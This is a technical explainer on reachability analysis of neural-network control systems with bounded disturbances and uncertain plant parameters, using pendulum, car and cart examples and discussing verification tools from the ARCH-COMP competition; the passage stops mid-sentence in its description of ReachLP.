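# Bounded disturbances and uncertain plant parameters in reachability analysis of neural network control systems

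## What is verified when the plant is not exactly known?

In a neural network control system, a trained neural network steers a machine, such as a car, a drone, a docking spacecraft or a robot arm. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and they use the same word for the equations that model it. The plant and its controller, the network, form a closed loop because the network's output changes how the machine moves, which changes the network's next input.

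Reachability analysis can prove properties of such a loop before the machine runs. A program takes the plant's equations, the network's weights and a set of possible starting states, and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach during some period. If that set contains no crash states, the modelled machine does not crash during that period. The proof may not hold for the real machine, because nobody knows a loaded drone's exact mass or the wind it will meet in ten seconds. Researchers therefore describe the unknown quantities by bounded sets instead of single numbers, and prove results that hold for every value in those sets.

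### The loop

A pendulum is enough to show the parts. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include one among the twelve benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. A ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless beam of length L, a torque T turns the beam, and friction with coefficient c resists the motion. With θ as the angle from upright, the equation of motion is

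θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − c θ′) / (m L²)

The first term is gravity, which pulls the pendulum away from upright. The second is the torque left after friction, divided by the pendulum's inertia. The state x = (θ, θ′) consists of the angle and the angular velocity. The benchmark sets m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, which gives θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The neural network sets the torque T by sample-and-hold control. Every 0.05 seconds it reads the state and computes a torque, which stays constant until the next reading while the plant evolves under its differential equation. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2023) defines a run of the loop in the same way. At the start of each control period, the control input u is computed from the current state, and the differential equation is solved with u fixed until the period ends. The resulting state starts the next period. *Safety Verification of Neural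 Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) adds a delay because a real network needs time to compute. In its model, the command computed from one reading takes effect only when the next period begins.

Most specifications require the plant to avoid a region, reach a region by a deadline, or both. For example, the pendulum can start with any angle θ between 1.0 and 1.175 and any θ′ between 0 and 0.2, and θ must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second.

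Whether the torque is held constant between samples can decide the outcome. Three of the four tools in the 2026 competition (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) verified the pendulum under sample-and-hold. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its developers analysed the same network and pendulum without the hold. That loop fails because a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set has not entered the required range by 0.5 seconds. The two results do not contradict each other, since they concern different loops.

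### Why "safe" is a proof and "unknown" is not a warning

The reachable set at time t contains every state the loop can be in at that time, from any allowed initial state. Simulation cannot determine this set. Uncertain initial states, inputs and parameters allow infinitely many trajectories, as the project description *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems (UnCoVerCPS)* points out, so simulation can miss one that enters the unsafe region.

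Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. Let R(t) be the true set and R̂(t) the computed one, so R(t) ⊆ R̂(t). If R̂(t) does not intersect the region A that the plant has to avoid, neither does R(t), so no run is in A at time t. Similarly, if R̂ at the deadline lies wholly inside a goal region G, every run is in G at the deadline. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) combines the two checks into one "reach-avoid" test. This test is also conservative, because it requires every run to be in the goal at the same final step rather than letting each run arrive at its own time.

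An overlap between R̂(t) and A does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run ever visits. A method is sound if every system it declares safe is safe, and complete if every system it declares unsafe is unsafe. Over-approximation makes a method sound but not complete, so a tool needs a third answer, such as "unknown", for when the sets overlap.

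*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one widely used verifier reaches the three answers. It first searches for a counterexample and returns "falsified" if it finds one. Otherwise it computes bounds over the whole input region, and where the bounds are too loose it splits the region into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. It returns "verified" if every piece passes, or "unknown" if it reaches the time limit first. A falsified verdict can be as rigorous as a verified one. For example, because numerical simulation has rounding errors, CORA re-checks a violating run with reachability analysis before reporting it.

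An "unknown" result means that a tool could not decide whether the system meets its specification with the settings and time allowed. In the competition's double pendulum benchmark, one of the two controllers must keep all four state variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second, starting from values between 1.0 and 1.3. CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds, but CROWN-Reach verified the same loop in 67 seconds by splitting the starting set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach verified it in about 14 minutes with 72 boxes. The other controller, labelled "more robust", has a tighter specification, and all three tools found a run that violates it. The spacecraft docking benchmark remains undecided because CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown", although the simulations appear to satisfy the specification.

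The ambiguity also appears in the small operations inside a tool. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition of the CORA *Manual* that when the software checks whether one set contains another, "true" is certain, but "false" may mean only that the software could not tell. The check now also returns a certificate that distinguishes a proven "false" from an undecided one.

### No tool can always answer

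Better software will return fewer "unknown" results but cannot eliminate them. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every plant and network whether the loop ever reaches a target region. Their networks use ReLU neurons, the common kind that output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise.

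The proof builds a control loop that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores a line number and two whole-number counters. Each line of its program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps if a counter is zero, or stops. Such machines can nevertheless carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a given program will ever stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with three inputs, for the line number and the two counters, and three outputs. One pass through the network carries out one line of the program. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state, P(x, u) = u, so the loop runs the program and reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts.

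This difficulty arises even with six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. Nothing about the plant is uncertain, so it comes from running the network repeatedly with no limit on the number of steps. A single pass is much easier to analyze. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that reachability for a single pass can be decided by guessing whether each ReLU neuron is on or off and then solving a linear program. The number of on-off patterns may be very large, but it is finite. The same reasoning covers a loop with a linear plant and a fixed number of steps, because the loop unrolls into one larger network.

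With no limit on the number of steps, Schilling and Zimmermann can still give a procedure for some plants, including linear ones, that checks one step, then two, then three, and so on. The procedure eventually detects any loop that can reach a bad state, but it runs forever on a safe loop, so it can't prove safety. The pendulum is also not a linear plant, because of its sine term. In practice, people who want safety proofs fix a time horizon and accept over-approximation.

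### Putting the unknowns into the claim

The competition's verification results for the pendulum hold for exactly m = 0.5 and L = 0.5, with no friction. A builder could not guarantee these conditions in a real pendulum. Scales and rulers have errors, the beam's weight shifts the effective length, and the joint has some friction that changes with wear and temperature. The motor may also deliver slightly more or less torque than the network commands, and someone may bump the table.

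Modest errors in mass or length can noticeably change the dynamics. If the mass can be off by 10 percent in either direction, the coefficient of the torque, nominally 8, can be anything from about 7.3 to 8.9. If the beam is 10 percent short, that coefficient rises to about 9.9. The pendulum also falls faster, because L appears in the gravity term too, and the coefficient of sin θ rises from 2 to 2.2.

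To cover such cases the model gets two more arguments:

x′ = f(x, u, w, p)

Here x′ is the rate of change of the state and u is the network's held output. The disturbance w stands for outside influences such as a push or a gust, and it has to stay in a bounded set W at every moment. The vector p lists the uncertain plant quantities, for the pendulum m, L and c, and takes its value from a bounded set P. There are several ways to write w and p into the equations, and the choice affects how hard the proof is. The claim itself has the same form in each case:

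*For every start x₀ in X₀, every p in P, and every signal w with w(t) in W at all times up to the horizon, the closed loop meets the specification.*

When the plant is not exactly known, the reachable set includes the states reached under every allowed disturbance and parameter value. In *An Introduction to CORA 2015*, Althoff defines it as all the states that solutions can reach at a given time, over all initial states in X₀, all input signals that stay in their set, and all parameter vectors in P. The uncertain inputs in this definition correspond to w. For discrete-time loops, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) gives the one-step version, in which the next set consists of f(x, π(x), w) for every x in the current set and every w in W, where π is the network. The same soundness argument applies, because it relied only on R(t) being contained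 in R̂(t).

The network is fixed before the "for every" applies, so the same weights must work for both a heavy ball and a light one. The pendulum's network receives only the angle and the velocity, so it has no direct information about which ball is attached. The signal w need not follow any pattern. It may be zero for most of a run and then be as large as W permits at the worst instant. The claim is false if it fails for even one combination of initial state, parameter and disturbance.

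Enlarging W or P can only add runs, so a proof for a large set also covers every smaller set inside it, but is harder to get. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies stability, rather than a timed specification, for disturbances as large as a fraction α of the control input. A single certificate then holds for, among others, every plant whose gain is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the nominal value. Guarantees can also hold without a time limit. Li and colleagues give a condition under which the state never leaves a certain set, whatever the disturbance within the bounds.

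A worst-case claim of this kind covers every value in W and P without assigning them probabilities, so Everett and colleagues can allow noise from unknown distributions as long as they know its bounds. A probabilistic claim limits how often failure happens. For example, Clavière and colleagues quote an aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Such a claim needs information about how likely different values are, which W and P do not contain.

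The claim is conditional on W and P. If a tool verifies the pendulum for masses from 0.45 to 0.55, the result does not establish anything about a mass of 0.56. The reachability computation takes both sets as given, so they must be justified separately, usually by measurements or engineering judgement. The form of f also needs such justification. If f describes a rigid beam, the result does not cover a beam that bends unless W is wide enough to include the effect of the bending.

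The competition's twelve benchmarks include very little uncertainty about the plant. None gives a range for a physical parameter such as mass or friction. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can choose among a few accelerations, and the unicycle model of a car has an explicit disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 added to the car's acceleration. For the single pendulum, P is one point and W contains only zero.

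## How are unknown forces and parameters written into the model?

The general model x′ = f(x, u, w, p) does not specify where the disturbance w and the parameters p enter the equations. An engineer who knows the pendulum's mass only to within 10 percent can model that uncertainty in several ways. Each way can cover every possible mass, but some also include motions that no pendulum could make, and a proof must then account for those motions too. The extra motions can make a claim false for the model even though it is true of every real pendulum.

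### Unknown forces

The simplest form is an additive disturbance:

x′ = f(x, u) + E w, with w(t) in W

The fixed matrix E determines which equations include w. A push on the pendulum changes its angular acceleration, but angular velocity is still the rate of change of the angle, so w appears only in the second equation, θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T + w. The range of w is the same at every angle, speed and torque.

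Engineers usually know a bound on the force, not on the acceleration it causes. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* therefore adds the pendulum's disturbance d to the torque T, as (T + d)/(mL²). The pendulum has mass m = 0.15 kg and length L = 0.5 m, and the unknown torque d is at most 0.075 N·m, a tenth of the motor's limit. Dividing by mL² = 0.0375 kg·m² gives an unknown acceleration of up to 2 rad/s². The same torque would accelerate a heavier pendulum less, so an acceleration bound that is right for one mass may be wrong for another.

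### Unknown coefficients

A multiplicative disturbance scales a coefficient a of the model:

a(1 + w), with |w| ≤ δ

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) model the acceleration of each vehicle in a line as σ(u)(1 + w), where σ smoothly limits the command u to between −10 and 10, and the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The acceleration can be off by almost 1 when the command is near the limit, but has no error when the command is zero. In their segway model, they multiply eleven coefficients by separate factors 1 + w₁ to 1 + w₁₁, each within 2 percent of 1.

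The third form keeps the physical quantity in the equations and gives it an interval, such as m in [0.45, 0.55] for the mass. The torque coefficient 1/(mL²) then ranges from 7.27 to 8.89. The nominal value of 8 is below the midpoint because the mass is in the denominator. A pendulum 10 percent lighter has a coefficient 11 percent larger, and one 10 percent heavier has a coefficient 9 percent smaller. The same interval can be written as 8.08(1 + w) with |w| ≤ 0.1, so for a single coefficient the interval and multiplicative forms describe the same set of plants. With either form, the modeler must separately choose whether the unknown may change during a run.

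For a linear plant, one can give every coefficient its own interval. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, study plants of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A_low ≤ A ≤ A_high and B_low ≤ B ≤ B_high

where the inequalities hold entry by entry. Such a set is called an interval matrix. It is easy to specify, because it requires only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the model.

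### Replacing an unknown mass by an unknown force

Some methods of robust control accept only additive disturbances, so their users convert parameter errors into that form. *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2021) gives the general recipe for a linear plant. If the true matrices differ from the nominal ones by Δ_A and Δ_B, the total error at each step is

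w̃ = Δ_A x + Δ_B u + w

and its size is at most ‖Δ_A‖·‖x‖max + ‖Δ_B‖·‖u‖max + ‖w‖max. One then discards the formula for w̃ and keeps only the bound.

For the pendulum, the exact equation with an unknown mass is

θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T + (1/(mL²) − 8) T

The bracket lies between −0.73 and 0.89. If the torque never exceeds 1 in size, the last term is at most about 0.89 rad/s² in size, so we can replace it with a free disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.89. A nominal coefficient of 8.08 would reduce the bound to 0.81. The replacement is sound because, for any mass in the range and any torque signal within this limit, the disturbance w(t) = (1/(mL²) − 8) T(t) stays within the bound and reproduces the true motion. A proof that holds for every allowed w therefore holds for every mass in the range.

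The bound relies on a limit on T, which can come from the motor's specifications. An error in a friction coefficient multiplies the velocity, so bounding its effect requires a limit on the velocity too. *A Simple Robust MPC* takes such limits from constraints that its controller enforces while planning. A neural network usually enforces no such constraints, so the verifier must also check that the reachable set stays in the region where the bound holds.

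The conversion has a more serious cost. The true error vanishes when the torque does, but w can still be 0.89. Suppose that near the upright position the network behaves like the simple controller T = −θ − θ′. Writing a for the torque coefficient, the linearized equation is

θ″ = (2 − a)θ − aθ′

For every fixed a between 7.27 and 8.89, the first term pulls the pendulum back and the second damps its motion, so it converges to upright for every mass in the range. In the converted model, however, a constant w = 0.89 can hold the pendulum still at θ ≈ 0.148, or 8.5 degrees from upright, where 2θ − 8θ + 0.89 = 0. The torque at that angle has size 0.148, so the real error there is at most 0.13 rad/s².

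Better software cannot recover the lost result, because the converted model itself does not converge. We can still prove that the pendulum ends up within some distance of upright. That may be enough for a timed specification with some margin, such as keeping θ between 0 and 1 for half a second.

Zhang and Xu avoid the problem by keeping the uncertainty in the coefficients. They assume that the network outputs zero at the origin, x = 0, so the matrices A and B both multiply zero there. The origin is therefore an equilibrium for every A and B in the set, and Zhang and Xu can certify that nearby states return to it.

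This advantage depends on the target needing no control effort. A hovering drone needs thrust equal to its weight, so the effect of an error in its mass never vanishes. The quadrotor benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues omits this effect. When the drone is level and not rotating, its vertical acceleration in the model is just −u₁/m, because the equation has already subtracted the thrust that balances gravity. Putting an interval on m in this equation would miss the main consequence of a wrong mass. If the controller supplies hover thrust for the nominal mass and the drone is 5 percent heavier, it accelerates downward at about 0.47 m/s² when u₁ = 0. The modeller has to restore the hover thrust to the equation before making the mass uncertain.

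Conversion can also discard information available to the controller. In *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025), the controller can measure a changing parameter at each step, so only its future values are uncertain. The paper combines the parameter error and the disturbance into one additive term and notes that the result may be overly conservative in this setting.

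### Coefficients that share a parameter

One physical quantity often appears in several coefficients. Suppose the pendulum's friction is known to be c = 0.1. Its uncertain mass then affects both the torque coefficient 1/(mL²) and the friction coefficient c/(mL²), which lies between 0.727 and 0.889. Both coefficients decrease as the mass increases, but giving each its own interval loses this link. The intervals allow the torque coefficient of the heaviest pendulum, 7.27, together with the friction coefficient of the lightest, 0.889, which would require c = 0.122. Together they allow any c from 0.082 to 0.122, so a proof has to cover errors of about 20 percent in c even though its value is known exactly.

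In Zhang and Xu's inverted pendulum, the only unknown is the length L, which lies between 0.49 and 0.51 m. The gravity coefficient g/L, the friction coefficient and the torque coefficient all depend on L, but each varies independently within its own interval. With g = 9.81, the gravity coefficient ranges from 19.2 to 20.0 and the torque coefficient from 25.6 to 27.8. The model therefore includes combinations that no real pendulum can have, such as the gravity coefficient for a length of 0.51 m with the torque coefficient for 0.49 m. Certification still succeeded for this small range of lengths, but the certified region shrank as the range grew.

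In larger models, more coefficients share the same parameters. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use a standard model of a car's sideways motion. The car's mass appears in five of the model's coefficients, and the stiffness of the front tyres appears in ten. Giving each coefficient its own interval would allow a different mass in each of the five. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) tests a network controller on plants drawn uniformly from a box of matrices, so each coefficient varies independently of the others.

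Polytopic uncertainty can keep the link. It consists of all weighted averages of a finite list of models:

A = λ₁A₁ + … + λ_N A_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

The matrix B is averaged with the same weights. The pendulum with unknown mass needs only two vertices, the lightest plant and the heaviest. Both coefficients that depend on the mass are proportional to 1/m, so their possible pairs of values form a line segment between the two vertices. This segment is a diagonal of the box formed by giving each coefficient its own interval.

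Another option is to keep the shared unknown as an explicit symbol. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, do this with a matrix zonotope, a set of the form

A = A⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₁A⁽¹⁾ + … + ρ_w A⁽ʷ⁾, with every ρ between −1 and 1

Each ρ carries an identifier so that the software can recognize the same unknown elsewhere in the calculation. The pendulum needs only one unknown, ρ, which appears in both the torque coefficient (8.08 + 0.808ρ) and the friction coefficient (0.808 + 0.0808ρ).

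Uncertain length is harder to model than uncertain mass because length does not enter every coefficient in the same way. In the frictionless benchmark pendulum, with g = 1 and m = 0.5, the gravity coefficient is 1/L and the torque coefficient is 2/L². As L varies from 0.45 to 0.55, the pair traces a curve from (2.22, 9.88) to (1.82, 6.61). A polytope with only these two end points as vertices is unsound, because the line between them passes through (2, 8.08) and misses the nominal pendulum at (2, 8). Adding a third vertex at (2.02, 8.08), where the tangents at the two ends of the curve meet, gives a triangle that contains the whole curve. Its area is about one fortieth of the area of the box formed by the two coefficient ranges. The triangle still contains some coefficient pairs that no length produces, and only a model with L as an explicit parameter excludes them all.

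### The cost of many unknowns

A box with n independent unknowns has 2ⁿ vertices, so the segway's eleven factors give 2,048. A method that tests each vertex separately would have to check all of them. Harapanahalli and Coogan instead use interval arithmetic to bound the dynamics over the whole box at once.

Interval matrices can have many more vertices. With n states and m inputs, A and B have n(n + m) entries in total, so Zhang and Xu count up to 2^(n(n+m)) vertices. They timed their vertex test on chains of one to four carts with springs and dampers, in which the stiffness and damping values were uncertain by 5 percent. The test took 0.1 seconds for one cart, 2.2 seconds for two and 673 seconds for three, and did not finish within three hours for four. Four carts have eight states and four inputs, which allows up to 2⁹⁶ vertices, although the actual number is smaller because many entries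 are known exactly. The physical model has only eight unknowns, four stiffness and four damping values, so a box of their possible values has 256 vertices. In this case, ignoring the parameters that entries share adds computation and includes plants that are physically impossible.

Zhang and Xu also derived looser tests that do not list the vertices. The fastest took 0.32 seconds for four carts. For three carts, it certified a region less than 1 percent smaller than the full vertex test did.

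### Unknown operators and quadratic constraints

All the forms so far need a formula with a few unknown numbers, but sometimes the engineer has only a limit on how wrong the model can be. Yin and colleagues describe such a plant as a known model connected to an unknown operator Δ. The operator receives a signal v from the plant, such as the torque command, and returns an error signal w = Δ(v). The proof assumes nothing about Δ except an inequality that v and w must satisfy.

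A norm bound limits the size of the error relative to the signal, |w| ≤ α|v|. Squaring both sides gives α²v² − w² ≥ 0. A sector bound is more precise about the sign of the error. It requires w to lie between the lines av and bv:

(w − av)(bv − w) ≥ 0

Both conditions are quadratic in v and w, so they are called quadratic constraints. Their general form is zᵀMz ≥ 0, where z contains v and w, and the matrix M encodes the bound.

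For the pendulum, one can write θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8(T + w) with |w| ≤ α|T|. Setting α = 0.111 covers every mass in the 10 percent range, since 8 × 1.111 is 8.89. It also covers many faults, such as a motor whose torque is sometimes 5 percent high and sometimes 8 percent low. The error goes to zero as the torque does, so convergence can still be proved. This bound does not cover a sticky gearbox that does not respond to small commands, because the error is then as large as the command and α would have to be 1.

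Reachability tools and neural network verifiers usually take inputs from a fixed box, but under a constraint such as |w| ≤ α|T|, the bound on w changes with T. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* therefore writes w = αw̃T, where w̃ is any number between −1 and 1. This turns the constraint back into a multiplicative disturbance, with w̃ as the input from a fixed box.

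Quadratic constraints can also replace known functions that are hard to analyse, as *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) points out. Yin and colleagues do this for the sine in the pendulum model by writing sin θ as θ minus an error. They show that the error lies between 0 and 0.087θ as long as the angle stays within 0.73 radians of upright. This simplifies the analysis, but the analysis then covers every function in that sector and holds only if the angle stays in that range. Yin and colleagues check afterwards that it does, using the region they certify.

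The different forms overlap. Zhang and Xu developed their tests partly because the earlier method for operators did not apply directly to interval matrices. But quadratic constraints can describe multiplication by any matrix in a polytope, so this is a limitation of that method, not of the operator form.

### Missing dynamics, gusts and drag

The constraint |w| ≤ α|v|, applied at each instant, fails for a motor that takes time to change its torque. If the command v drops from 1 to 0, the motor still delivers some torque for a moment, so the error w is nonzero while v is zero, and no value of α satisfies the constraint. Widening the interval for m or L does not help either, because the model lacks a state for the motor's torque.

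An integral quadratic constraint can include the motor by limiting the accumulated error. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) requires the integral of α²v² − w² from the start to any later time to be non-negative. The error w may then exceed α|v| for a while if it was below that bound earlier. Filters applied to v and w can narrow the set further, for example to operators that are linear and do not change over time. Yin and colleagues used this kind of constraint for unknown steering dynamics in their car, with a gain of at most 0.1. A gain that small may exclude an ordinary slow actuator, because the error just after an abrupt change of command is as large as the change.

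The operator Δ cannot represent wind, because Yin and colleagues assume that Δ returns zero when its input is zero, and a gust can push a drone even when its controller is doing nothing. An additive disturbance covers the gust, and a model can contain both an additive term and an operator. An additive term also covers a slow motor if the torque has a known limit, but then, as with the mass, convergence can no longer be proved.

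Air drag depends on the state. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, drag enters the equation for the rate of change of acceleration as −kv², where v is now the car's speed and k is fixed at 0.0001. If k were instead uncertain by 20 percent, an interval for k would describe the error exactly, from zero at standstill to 0.018 at a speed of 30. An additive bound must assume a top speed and apply the error at that speed to all speeds. A sector bound also needs a top speed, because v² eventually rises above any straight line, but its error shrinks as the car slows down.

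A headwind of speed s changes the drag to k(v + s)², which expands to kv² + 2kvs + ks². The middle term acts like a multiplicative disturbance on the speed and the last like an additive one, but all three terms contain k and the last two contain s. If k is uncertain by 20 percent, the car travels at 30 and the wind lies between −5 and 5, the drag ranges from 0.050 to 0.147. Bounding the three terms separately gives a range of 0.036 to 0.147, so the model would allow drag almost 30 percent below the true minimum.

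## How do tools carry uncertainty through the control loop?

Once an engineer has chosen the disturbance set W and the parameter set P, a tool combines them with the set of possible states in each control period. Tools store these sets in different forms, such as boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models. The form affects which uncertainties a tool can handle and whether it preserves the dependence of the network's output on the state. If that dependence is lost, a controller that corrects errors can appear to make them worse.

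### One control period

Suppose the set X̂ₖ contains every state the plant can be in when the network takes its k-th reading. A typical tool then works through four steps:

1. It bounds the network's output u = π(x) for all x in X̂ₖ.
2. It encloses every solution of x′ = f(x, u, w, p) over the period, with u held fixed, w(t) anywhere in W and p anywhere in P. This gives a tube of states covering the times between readings, and a set of states for the end of the period.
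3. It compares the tube with the specification.
4. It replaces the end set by a simpler set that contains it, and this becomes X̂ₖ₊₁.

The network reads the competition's pendulum every 0.05 seconds, so one second takes 20 rounds. The result is sound by induction, as *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows for discrete-time loops. The first set contains all the allowed starting states. If X̂ₖ contains every true state at step k, then X̂ₖ₊₁ contains every true state at the next step, because enlarging the set of starting points cannot remove any end points. A step may therefore enlarge the set as long as it keeps every true state.

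The simplest way to include an additive disturbance is a Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of another:

S₁ ⊕ S₂ = {s₁ + s₂ : s₁ in S₁, s₂ in S₂}

For example, [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−1.1, 1.1]. The sum pairs each state with each disturbance, so it covers the worst disturbance for every state. A tool that adds the disturbance set W again in each period also covers disturbances that change from one period to the next. In continuous time, the disturbance acts throughout the period, so the tool has to include it in the integration.

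An uncertain parameter usually multiplies another quantity, such as torque or speed. A Minkowski sum cannot represent this product, so the tool needs a way to bound it.

### Linear bounds

Many tools bound the network by a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that enclose its output on a given region Z:

A_low x + b_low ≤ π(x) ≤ A_up x + b_up, for all x in Z

The calculation starts by bounding the output of each neuron. If the input x of a ReLU neuron lies between ℓ < 0 and h > 0, its output is at most h(x − ℓ)/(h − ℓ) and at least αx for any α between 0 and 1. If the input cannot change sign, the neuron is linear over that range and the bound is exact. With a wider set of states, more neurons have inputs that can change sign, so the bounds on the whole network are looser.

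Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN combines these lines by working backward from the output. It replaces each nonlinear operation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the operation's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. This takes about as much computation as a gradient. Plain interval arithmetic instead passes a separate range through each operation from front to back, so it doesn't track that two neurons respond to the same input.

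The same software bounds products with McCormick envelopes, which are linear functions that enclose xy when x and y each have a known range. In the pendulum model, a 10 percent error in the mass puts the torque coefficient a between 7.27 and 8.89. If the torque T can range from −1 to 1, then at T = 0 and a = 8.08 the envelopes allow aT to be anywhere between −0.81 and 0.81, although its true value is zero. Replacing the unknown mass with an additive disturbance gave the same error of 0.81. But the envelope's error shrinks in proportion to the range of T, so if the reachable set contracts until T stays within 0.1 of zero, the error falls to about 0.08.

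### Why the plant and the network need a joint bound

Consider a car whose offset from the centre of its lane is x metres. Once a second, a network shifts the car by u and a crosswind shifts it by w, which is at most 0.1 metres in either direction:

x⁺ = x + u + w

Suppose the network's output is always within 0.05 of −0.5x, so it removes about half of any offset. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.55 and 0.55. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a car that is 1 metre to the right and steers 0.55 metres further right. The next computed set runs from −1.65 to 1.65. Its limit rises to 2.63 after another step, then to 4.09, and keeps growing.

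The real network never steers right when the car is far to the right. Substituting its linear bounds into the plant equation before looking for extremes gives

0.5x − 0.15 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.15

The next set now runs from −0.65 to 0.65. The limit then falls to 0.475, then 0.388, and approaches 0.3 metres. Both calculations are sound and use the same bounds on the network and the wind. The first adds the sizes of x and u, while the second lets −0.5x cancel part of x before taking the maximum. The remaining uncertainty of 0.15 consists of 0.1 from the wind and 0.05 from the gap between the network's two bounds, which acts like an extra disturbance.

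*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) criticizes earlier methods for applying both extremes of control at every state. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) calls this the input-output approach and points out that it treats the controller as an adversary. It calls the alternative the functional approach, which combines approximations of the plant and network as functions of the state. The functional approach gives tighter sets but usually requires more computation.

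With α,β-CROWN, a user can get a joint bound by writing the whole closed loop as one computation graph, a network of elementary operations that includes the plant's equations and the neurons. The software then bounds x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) directly. Li and colleagues allow a graph to have several inputs, each with its own set, so w and p can be inputs alongside x, although the state is the only input in their reachability example. Applying the bounds repeatedly gives a set for each later step, but keeping only a box between steps discards the relationships between state variables.

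### Moving the faces of a box

The tool immrax can represent the reachable set by a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Jafarpour and colleagues describe the method behind this. They replace the plant's n differential equations by 2n equations, one for each face of the box:

lower face i: x̲ᵢ′ = minimum of fᵢ(z, w)
upper face i: x̄ᵢ′ = maximum of fᵢ(z, w)

Here f already includes the network. The minimum is over every w in W and every state z on that face of the box, where zᵢ = x̲ᵢ and the other variables can take any value within the box. The maximum is over every w in W and every state on the opposite face. Jafarpour and colleagues call the result an embedding system. Solving it once from the corners of the starting box gives a box that contains the reachable set at every later time.

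At every instant, the analysis applies the worst disturbance for each face of the box separately. If an unknown acceleration of at most δ acts on the pendulum, the upper limit on its angular velocity rises δ faster and the lower limit falls δ faster. A user can include an uncertain mass by treating the torque coefficient as another component of w. The analysis may then use the lightest pendulum for the upper face and the heaviest for the lower face, and may switch both a moment later, so the box also covers masses that change during the run.

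The exact minimum and maximum are usually too hard to find, so the method uses interval bounds on f, which depend on how the formula is written. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 and 4 for (x₁ + x₂)². The expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², gives −2 and 4 because the calculation treats the three terms as unrelated. This widening of the bounds is called dependency loss, and it happens when a tool does not track which quantities share a source.

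Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the effect of feedback with a two-variable linear plant and a linear controller:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

Three methods can be used to search for boxes that the closed loop never leaves. The input-output approach finds none, even though the plant is stable without control. The interconnection method bounds the controller separately on each face of the box. On the upper face for x₂, x₂ is large, so the term −3x₂ helps keep the state inside, but the method treats the x₁ in the plant and the x₁ in the controller as unrelated. The interaction method combines the two x₁ terms before bounding them, so x₁ − 3x₁ becomes −2x₁. For boxes with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, the interconnection method certifies those with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.5 and 1.25, and the interaction method raises the upper limit to 2.5.

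Adding a disturbance |w| ≤ δ to the second equation shows how much this reduces the certified robustness. On the upper x₂ face of the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the interaction method bounds x₂′ by 2 − 5 + δ, so it can certify any δ up to 3. For the same loop, the interconnection method bounds x₂′ by 4 − 5 + δ, so it can certify δ only up to 1.

The interaction method is generally slower than the interconnection method because it needs linear bounds on the network and bounds on the plant's derivatives. The interconnection method works with any interval bounds. The Python version of both methods handled a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

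In the 2026 competition, immrax used the interconnection method for the cruise-control benchmark and verified it in 0.12 seconds. For several other benchmarks, it used a newer algorithm that moves the faces of a polytope, and these faces need not line up with the state variables. All the times that Sasaki and colleagues report for immrax are for loops without sample-and-hold.

### Solving for the extremes

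ReachLP, the method of Everett and colleagues, handles discrete-time plants of the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + ω

where c is a known input and ω is process noise, their name for the additive disturbance. The noise has a lower and an upper limit in each coordinate. At each step, the method asks how far the next state can extend in a chosen direction d. With perfect measurements, its answer is

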